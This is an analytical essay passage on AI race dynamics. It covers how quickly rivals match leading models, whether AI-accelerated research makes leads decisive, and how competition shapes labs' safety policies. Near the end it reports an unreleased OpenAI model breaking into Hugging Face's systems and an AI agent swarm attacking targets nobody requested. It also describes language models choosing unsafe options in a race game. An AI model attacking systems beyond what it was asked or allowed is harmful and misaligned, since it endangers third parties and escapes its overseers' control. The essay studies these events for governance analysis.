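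So falling behind seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth, but it still sold far more than before. It is also hard to tell whether customers left for a better model or a cheaper one. Anthropic's own price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan.

Even a brief lead can be worth a lot to a company this large. If a better model raised Anthropic's sales by 10% until a rival matched it, the increase would be $565 million a month at the third quarter's rate, or about $2.3 billion over four months, before the cost of the extra computing. A company a tenth of the size would earn a tenth as much from the same percentage increase over the same period.

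Customers can switch quickly, which makes the timing of a release matter more. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for the amount of text its models process, with a smaller part from subscriptions. A customer who pays by usage can send its next request to another company. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models. New models there gained users rapidly, then levelled off within weeks, and many apps used several models at once.

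### Has AI become a commodity?

In May 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans told a conference that AI models had become *commodities*, products such as wheat or copper that buyers choose on price, with little concern for who made them. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*, reports that Evans saw no lasting barrier to new competitors apart from the enormous cost. Evans expected companies to compete instead on the products they built with the models.

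The short lags support Evans's claim that nobody can keep an ability to itself for long. But the prices don't fit a commodity market. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Yet open models' share of the text processed stayed below 30%, according to the passage of the study quoted in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. If customers had thought the models interchangeable, hardly anyone would have paid the higher price.

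AISI's tests show that customers can pay far more than necessary for some tasks. On cybersecurity tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and an open model from DeepSeek cost $0.28. Using the cheaper model for a thousand such tasks would save about $9,000 in the first comparison and $12,000 in the second. But the more expensive model might be the only one that can do slightly harder tasks.

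Open models have since become much more widely used. Mozilla reports that by August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter were open. That month, DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had handled the most requests there for 51 weeks. But *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that weekly use of the leading American labs' closed models on OpenRouter also rose after R1 came out, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion *tokens* (small pieces of text). OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and its customers can switch models unusually easily, so open models are probably less popular elsewhere.

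Open and closed models increasingly do different work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter, describes open models taking large volumes of cheap work while closed models take work that is worth more to the customer. The Toulouse economists' model predicts this split. In it, customers with little at stake move to the free AI model, those with a lot at stake stay with the closed one, and the closed lab cuts its prices mainly for customers in between.

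A lab's gain from cutting its price is less clear. In *State of AI*, a model that was 10% cheaper was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. But cheaper models also tend to be worse, which could hide the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when the price falls, use rises by a slightly larger percentage. If that is right, a price cut leaves a lab's revenue about the same and raises its computing costs.

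Anthropic's existing customers don't behave as if AI models were interchangeable. They spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, based on the retention figure in its filing. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to more than 11,900. *Anthropic* (2026), by the investment research firm PitchBook, argues that half of a lead in test scores disappears within 6 to 12 months, but that customers who have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their work find it hard to leave.

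Evans was therefore partly right about where the advantage would come from. Cloutier and his co-authors preferred Fable 5 for their own work, even though the open model Kimi K3 may have scored higher on their tests, partly because Anthropic had built better products around Fable 5. Customers who seem to be paying for the best model are partly paying for the software that comes with it. A rival doesn't acquire that complementary asset by matching the model's test scores.

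### Why spending keeps rising

Even if a lead lasts only a few months, it may pay for itself before anyone matches it, which could explain why the leaders keep spending more to get the next one. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure in late 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. These figures suggest that copying does not make the whole business unprofitable.

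OpenAI's GPT-5 is a less encouraging case. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI kept about 30% of the revenue from running the model, or about $3 billion, after paying for computing. But OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, and Gemini 3 Pro overtook GPT-5 about three months after it. Some of that research must have helped later models too, so GPT-5's earnings didn't need to cover all of it, but the model seems to have led for too short a time to cover its share.

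Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a lab can lose money even if every model is profitable. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million the following year. If the lab spends $1 billion that year on the model's successor, it reports a loss of $800 million. Spending this way works only while each model earns more than it cost, and the lab can't yet know whether its newest and most expensive model will.

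The spending itself may also keep rivals out. By early November 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Having capacity in advance clearly helps. Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on computing rented at short notice, and said this was the main reason it made a loss, because such computing costs much more than computing under long contracts.

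But heavy spending has not stopped others from building good models. Interconnects finds it surprising that the leading closed labs had not pulled further ahead by mid-2026, given how much more computing power they have for training and research. It notes that training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with running one for many customers. Scale may therefore limit how many companies can serve the whole market, but not how many can match the leader's last model.

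That could change if the followers run out of money. Interconnects expected Chinese open labs to have trouble raising funds as early as late 2026, and their models to be weaker three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag in November shows no such weakness, but it may be too early for any to appear.

Large commitments also make it harder for a lab to stop racing. Tully calculated that Anthropic could not cancel about $441 billion of its contracts, so it must pay even if customers don't want the computing. Like the quantitative funds of 2007, a lab with fixed bills might take more risk if copying cut its profits. Releasing a better model sooner would be one way to raise its prices again.

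Investors who keep paying for OpenAI's losses must expect it to earn far more later than it does now, since neither quick profits nor scale explains their support. Investors also expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion when it sold its shares, or 27 to 30 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate.

A high valuation doesn't prove that investors expect a single winner, though. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and a company growing that fast could become worth trillions while sharing the market with several others. In Gan's terms, only the value that depends on finishing first gives a lab a reason to rush, and investors might be paying for the business that every lab keeps no matter who finishes first.

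Anthropic gives more weight to how it ranks against its rivals when it describes its own prospects. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, the core of the company's plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

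## Whether AI that does AI research would make a short lead decisive

AI developers use their models to build better models. If the lab with the best model also does the fastest research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of wearing off. By contrast, the batters Oakland bought did not help it find its next bargain, and a faster link between Chicago and New York did not help a trading firm build the next one. If a lead in AI does grow this way, baseball, chess and finance would be poor guides to what being first is worth.

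### How much faster the research has become

The best public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

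Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could "accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use what it has learned, so its lead depends partly on secrecy.

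In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version called it plausible that the speedup had already passed that level. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

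Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more:

1. A model's ability depends on its training computing as well as on the methods its developers use. If computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
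2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, four times the labour only doubles the pace. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore raises the figure to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close, though both figures are rough.

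Anthropic's acceleration may instead be a one-off gain that OpenAI got a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which would make sense if part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which favours its view, but outsiders cannot judge how strongly.

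### The same lag and a bigger gap

When one lab follows the same path as another some months later, the capability gap between them equals the pace of progress times the lag. OpenAI's best model scored 154.2 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025 and 159.4 in April 2026, a pace of about 14 points a year. At that pace, a rival four months behind would score about 4.7 points lower (14 × 4/12).

Now suppose the leader builds an AI that triples the pace of its research, to 42 points a year, and the follower has to build its own, which it does four months later. In those four months the leader gains 14 points and the follower gains 4.7, so the gap triples from 4.7 points to 14. After that, both advance at 42 points a year, so the gap stays at 14 points and the follower remains four months behind, as it was at the start.

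The result depends on when the follower speeds up and by how much. This is where the two labs would stand 16 months after the leader tripled its pace:

| What the follower does | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Triples its pace on the same day as the leader | 4.7 points | 1.3 months |
| Triples its pace four months later | 14 points | 4 months |
| Doubles its pace four months later | 28 points | 8 months |
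| Never speeds up | 42 points | 12 months |

For comparison, about 14 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.7, and about 28 separate the original GPT-4 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out almost three years later.

In the first row, access is fully universal because the follower can use the leader's AI for its own research as soon as the leader can. This keeps the gap from growing. In the other rows, the leader has the AI to itself for at least four months. In the bottom two rows, the gap would also keep widening because the follower is still slower.

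Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months. They have trailed by an average of 8 points, which is already more than the simple calculation gives. Progress of 24 points a year would produce both figures, but so could a few large jumps by the leading labs.

### How a lead could keep growing

The table assumes that the pace changes only once. If each better model speeds up research again, even a follower that copies the leader's whole path will fall further behind in capability. In Gan's model of the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff, the same amount of computing power produces progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. The first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

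If a follower repeats this path three months behind, Gan's equations put the leader ahead by 4% of the scale three months after it starts. When the leader finishes, the follower is only about halfway.

Having less computing can have a similar effect. In the same model, a lab that starts level with the leader but uses half as much computing for capability research is 44% of the way along the scale when the leader completes the takeoff period, and finishes about four months later. Whether the lead is decisive then depends on what the leader can do in those four months with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, while its rival has nothing comparable. It might secure customers and computing that the rival can't win back, or just earn extra revenue.

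In Gan's contest formula, a three-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize by about 1.25 at any stage of the race. That may be too low for the last three months. A lab that expects a lead to count for more near the end has good reason to hurry long before then, and it will hurry even if the expectation turns out to be wrong.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explores a similar process in whole economies. Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy that is 25% larger than another stays 25% larger if both grow at the same rate. But if AI could do mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more labour, which would produce more output, and its growth would keep accelerating. In the paper's simplest case, with no trade or copying, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size.

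Suppose economy A starts with an output of 100 and grows at 10% a year, economy B starts at 80 and grows at 8%, and each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's size relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 times |
| 5 | 200 | 133 | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 1,000 | 286 | 3.5 times |
| 9.9 | 10,000 | 385 | 26 times |

The formula gives A infinite output in year 10, so it must stop holding before then. A can still get far ahead of B with finite output.

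Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries can trade with each other and grow as one economy. The leader, or its trading bloc, would therefore need more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks an AI lead could plausibly take it past half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive at first, but a government that expected to dominate within a few years might consider it worthwhile.

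### What could keep followers close

Forethought is most persuaded by the objection that followers can copy the leader. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling AI services and new machines abroad, even as they competed fiercely to do so. Much of the manufacturing would also happen abroad, since most of the world's workers and machines are outside any one country. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world, but still finds this "strikingly plausible".

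Copying is less useful when progress is fast. If a copy takes two months to make, it will be 2.3 points out of date when progress is 14 points a year, and 7 points out of date when progress is 42 points a year. A lab that uses AI for most of its research could also share its secrets with fewer people, so fewer could leak them or take them to a competitor.

A shortage of computing power could slow everyone. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, half spent writing code and analysing results and half spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times as fast, the project still takes five and a half weeks, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Cotra makes the more generous assumption that extra labour can partly make up for missing experiments, but even then, ten times the labour with the same computing power improves methods only about 3.2 times as fast.

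I don't think this objection helps followers much. If it is right, the leader can't accelerate as fast, but computing power also matters more, and the leader may well have more of it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

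Diminishing returns give followers a better chance, because the leader reaches the hard problems first. Cotra explains that a lab needs more and more help from AI just to maintain a faster pace, since each new improvement takes more work to find. A follower still has easier discoveries left to make, and it can often see from the leader's products which ones are worth looking for.

Followers also have AI that does research. Suppose the leader's model multiplies its research labour by ten and the follower's slightly older model multiplies its labour by seven. If both have the same computing power, Cotra's square-root rule implies that the follower's methods improve 84% as fast as the leader's. A little copying could make up the difference. A short lead would become decisive only if small differences between models produced large differences in research speed. That might happen if research sped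 up sharply at some threshold, such as when an AI can run a whole project without a person, and the leader crossed it months before anyone else.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

All this assumes we know how far ahead the leader is, but public models are an imperfect guide. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it.

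The real lag is the lag between public releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the public lag is four months, and the leader waited six weeks to release while the follower waited two weeks, the follower is about five months behind. If both waited equally long, the public lag equals the real lag. If the leader never releases its best model, a follower can appear to have caught up when it hasn't.

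Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. The little public data from inside Anthropic suggests a smaller gap, at least for some models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found two unreleased models on METR's graph within 1.7 points of public models with the same date. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. But dprkay took the unreleased and public models to be different versions of the same underlying models, so the comparison shows little about how far ahead an entirely new model might be.

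Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. Including unreleased internal models makes that less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models with far more computing power than their customers do. A rival that rents the same model may therefore get much less research out of it.

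Secrecy can also lengthen the lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a rival can't respond to progress it hasn't seen.

### Which observations would favour each side

Anthropic's scores over the next year should help show why they began rising faster. If the cause was a one-off gain from training models to reason, the scores should keep rising in a roughly straight line at the new, steeper slope. If AI is compounding its own progress, the line should keep getting steeper. If it steepens without a matching increase in computing, that would also count against the idea that experiments are the bottleneck.

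The outcome depends just as much on how much the other labs speed up. If they speed up by a similar amount a few months after Anthropic, the lag will stay short and the gap in capability will settle at a new level. If they speed up by less, both the lag and the gap will keep growing. To measure this, researchers would need to date each model from when its developer began using it. They would also need to report the gap in capability as well as in months, because the lag can shrink when the capability gap does not. In the first row of the table, the lag falls from 4 months to 1.3 while the follower remains exactly as far behind in capability.

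The leading labs' decisions about what to sell also suggest how much they value a private head start in research. A lab that keeps putting its best models on sale soon after building them presumably values the revenue more. If it withheld a model that it considered safe and that customers wanted to buy, it would probably have decided that the head start was worth more than the sales.

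## How developers treat safety when rivals are close

Race models describe how developers would act if they always chose what benefited them most. Real people may be more or less careful than these models predict. Experiments with volunteers provide some evidence, as do AI companies' policies and the agreements they sign.

### A race for points

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online to play companies developing a technology. In each round, paired players simultaneously chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. They also earned a small number of points immediately. An Unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe choice earned 1 and 0.6 points respectively.

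The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. This risk rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

These rules give the following average earnings in a nine-round race:

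| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice against a Safe rival | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 | 5 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe wins the whole prize and takes only a 10% risk, even under the highest maximum risk. This is the same undercutting as in Armstrong's model. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe when the maximum risk is 90%, they earn about an eighth of what they would have earned by staying Safe.

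Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who liked risk in a separate task to choose Unsafe more often, but people's choices in that task did not predict how they played.

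They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that people responded to what their rival had just done. When the players were level and a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later.

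The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. This result barely reached statistical significance in one analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being further ahead was slightly in the opposite direction. These patterns came from searching the data, so another experiment would need to test them before anyone relied on them.

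### When language models play

Both researchers also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven language models' first five rounds of the two-player game with those of the human participants.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
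| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, another Gemini, fell between the last two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but the average doesn't show how much people differed from one another. A computer search found eleven common sequences of play, and people used all of them. Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's games followed three of these sequences, and all of Claude Opus 5's followed two.

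The models also responded to different things. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. The distance between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). A prompt that described the company's executive as fond of risk reversed this pattern, and GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

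Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, an older, small model, 685 questions about the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Changing the story used to present the game shifted its share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points. A model's choices in this game are therefore poor evidence of its general attitude to safety and no evidence of how careful its developer is.

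### What a game for small stakes can show

The human experiment shows that ordinary people will take large risks when a small lead wins everything, even if they would suffer the setback themselves. It also suggests that carelessness can spread from one competitor to another. But everyone had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe just for the extra points in each round.

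The participants risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company also endangers people who never agreed to take part. That could make real developers more careful, because of conscience, reputation and regulators, or less careful, because others would bear most of the harm. We can't tell which effect is larger from a few minutes of play for small sums.

The experiment also kept the prize at 100 points, so it did not test whether players would race less for a smaller prize. The pay-offs suggest that they would. At the 90% level, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe gains about 40 points when the prize is 100, but only about 4 when it is 10. A follow-up that varied the prize would be more relevant to the spread of AI than one that varied the risk again.

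### What companies say they will do about careless rivals

Companies' written policies show a similar response to rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards its models need before release. In April 2025 the company added a clause saying it "may adjust" those requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause sets four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

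There is a reasonable argument for relaxing safeguards in response to rivals. If anyone can already download a model that helps plan a cyberattack, a second such model adds less danger than the first did. Strict safeguards on the second model might then burden its developer heavily and protect few people.

But the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose OpenAI requires ten safeguards for a certain kind of model and a rival releases a similar model with four. OpenAI could drop to five and still be more protective than its rival. Any other company with the same clause could do the same. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that condition.

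Open-weight models now trail the leading models in cybersecurity skills by only months. A rival could therefore release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards soon after OpenAI releases its own. OpenAI might then relax its requirements under the clause, so the spread of AI can weaken safeguards even if developers gain nothing by being first.

OpenAI is changing its safety rules again. In May, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had determined that its forthcoming Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

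Anthropic moved from a strict safety promise to a more flexible one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy specified the protections required at each capability level. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

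On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. One executive told TIME that it made little sense to take on such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member said the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance.

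The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators.

Anthropic's change is the clearest case of a leading developer citing competition as a reason for weakening a safety commitment. But the executive said competition was only part of the reasoning, and an old commitment can be flawed for reasons unrelated to competition. The change also doesn't show that Anthropic went on to train or release a model that the earlier policy would have stopped.

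Both companies' policies resemble a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han call "Conditionally Safe", in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. Two players who follow it choose Safe in every round. But if one of them chooses Unsafe once, perhaps by mistake, the other copies it in the next round, and the two then take turns choosing Unsafe until the race ends. Companies can also misjudge one another's safeguards, whereas players in the experiment saw every choice their rival made.

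### Shorter tests and ignored warnings

There is less evidence about what developers do than about what they promise. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. The company's framework combined automated tests with in-depth reviews. Automated tests can be faster without being less thorough, so a shorter review isn't necessarily worse, though it leaves less time to investigate odd results. Fortune also reported criticism that the framework had turned a mandatory test of whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy into a voluntary consideration.

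A more serious report came out on 29 September 2026. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times had found that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, some of OpenAI's staff had already pointed out the danger, and the company's problem was more than a lack of time to find it.

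Neither report establishes that close rivals were the reason. Managers also ignore warnings because they think them exaggerated or because acting on them would cost money. The evidence from high-speed trading is stronger on this point, because firms admitted skipping checks to save time. To get comparable evidence about AI, researchers would need to ask many developers which tests they had dropped, how long each test took and what they thought a rival was about to release.

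At least one developer, Anthropic, knows about the danger and has decided to continue. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### Restraint that costs something

Some developers have also given up an advantage for safety. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

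Moonshot had a good reason to do this during training, because it can't monitor how people use a model they have downloaded. The sacrifice was also limited, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far above its predecessor's 33% and was still the best open model on Raschka's index in early December. So a developer in a close contest will sometimes accept a worse test result, at least if it expects to keep its place. It is less clear whether Moonshot would have accepted second place.

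A month before the Moonshot release, Amodei (2026), the head of one of the leading labs, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

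Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous AI might behave. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
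2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance without checks. Governments would have to support this, partly because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to only the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow anything down. The second step limits speed and depends on the other companies, so the proposal is consistent with what Anthropic had said about rivals in February. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, the kind of openness the first step provides can help rivals keep to a common pace.

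The other leaders' first reactions were friendly. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and said of the outside evaluators, "we will do the same", and that Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had the promised access, and in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators.

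The agreement on evaluators therefore led to action, but the agreement on speed did not. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compared joint restraint to the group of oil-producing countries that limit their output together. Hoffman doubted that it would happen, because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to take part and technology executives compete by instinct. President Trump also rejected the idea. Grech reports that Trump said it would give China an advantage, and that neither Altman nor Musk defended it in the following days.

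Others distrusted the person proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition for market share and investors' money was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Karpf also objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

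This objection has some force. If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its place, and Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage. But letting the leader keep its lead also makes the proposal practical, because a leader would be unlikely to sign a plan that required giving it up. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a reason to have someone else set the pace, though it doesn't show that the pace is safe.

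### An accord about audits

On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Gan describes the four layers of checks the accord asks each company to set up:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
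- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, while Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The agreement contains no penalties, and companies don't have to publish their audit results. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and the agreement mentions that laws might follow. Amodei signed but described it as only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

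The accord does not address how fast anyone may develop AI, which may be why so many rivals could sign it. Meta signed it twelve days after Hoffman reported that Zuckerberg was unwilling to take part in joint restraint.

Even so, shared audit requirements could reduce the temptation to skip tests. Suppose two labs both plan to release a model on 1 May. If a four-week audit delays both releases to 29 May, neither lab falls behind the other. But if one lab does only a two-week audit, it can release two weeks before its rival. The accord therefore has to specify how thorough an audit must be and include a way to detect when a company does less.

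Gan uses his race model to estimate how much improving safety work would help without a limit on speed. If the audits led all three labs to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs devoted the same 25% to safety and also followed a common rule on capability research, it would be 4%. These percentages are only illustrative. The audits alone help less because each lab would still gain as much as before by arriving a month earlier.

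### Which loss are companies afraid of?

A developer may fear that whichever rival wins the race will dominate the industry permanently, in which case it could lose everything by falling behind. Or it may only fear that customers will switch to whichever model is currently best, so that it loses some sales until its next release. The spread of AI should weaken the fear of permanent defeat. It does much less to reduce the fear of short-term lost sales, and may increase it by giving customers more good models to choose from.

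Suppose a lab is considering a month of extra safety tests. The delay would cost it $100 million in sales to customers who switch to a rival. It would also lower the lab's chance of winning a lasting $50 billion prize by half a percentage point, an expected loss of $250 million.

| | Lost sales | Expected loss of the prize | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can't copy the winner | $100 million | $250 million | $350 million |
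| Copying cuts the prize to $5 billion | $100 million | $25 million | $125 million |
| Copying also brings in more rivals and doubles the lost sales | $200 million | $25 million | $225 million |

In this example, copying makes the delay cheaper but not free. A lab would be willing to run tests worth $250 million to it in either of the last two cases, but tests worth $150 million only in the second of those. A lab that considered only this quarter's sales would see no benefit from the smaller prize.

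In an essay about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because those who lead can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. This lasting advantage would go to a group of countries rather than a company. Amodei similarly writes that a careful developer that declined to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers. Copying the leader's AI would ease the fear of a rival country leading only if it also stopped that country from setting the rules.

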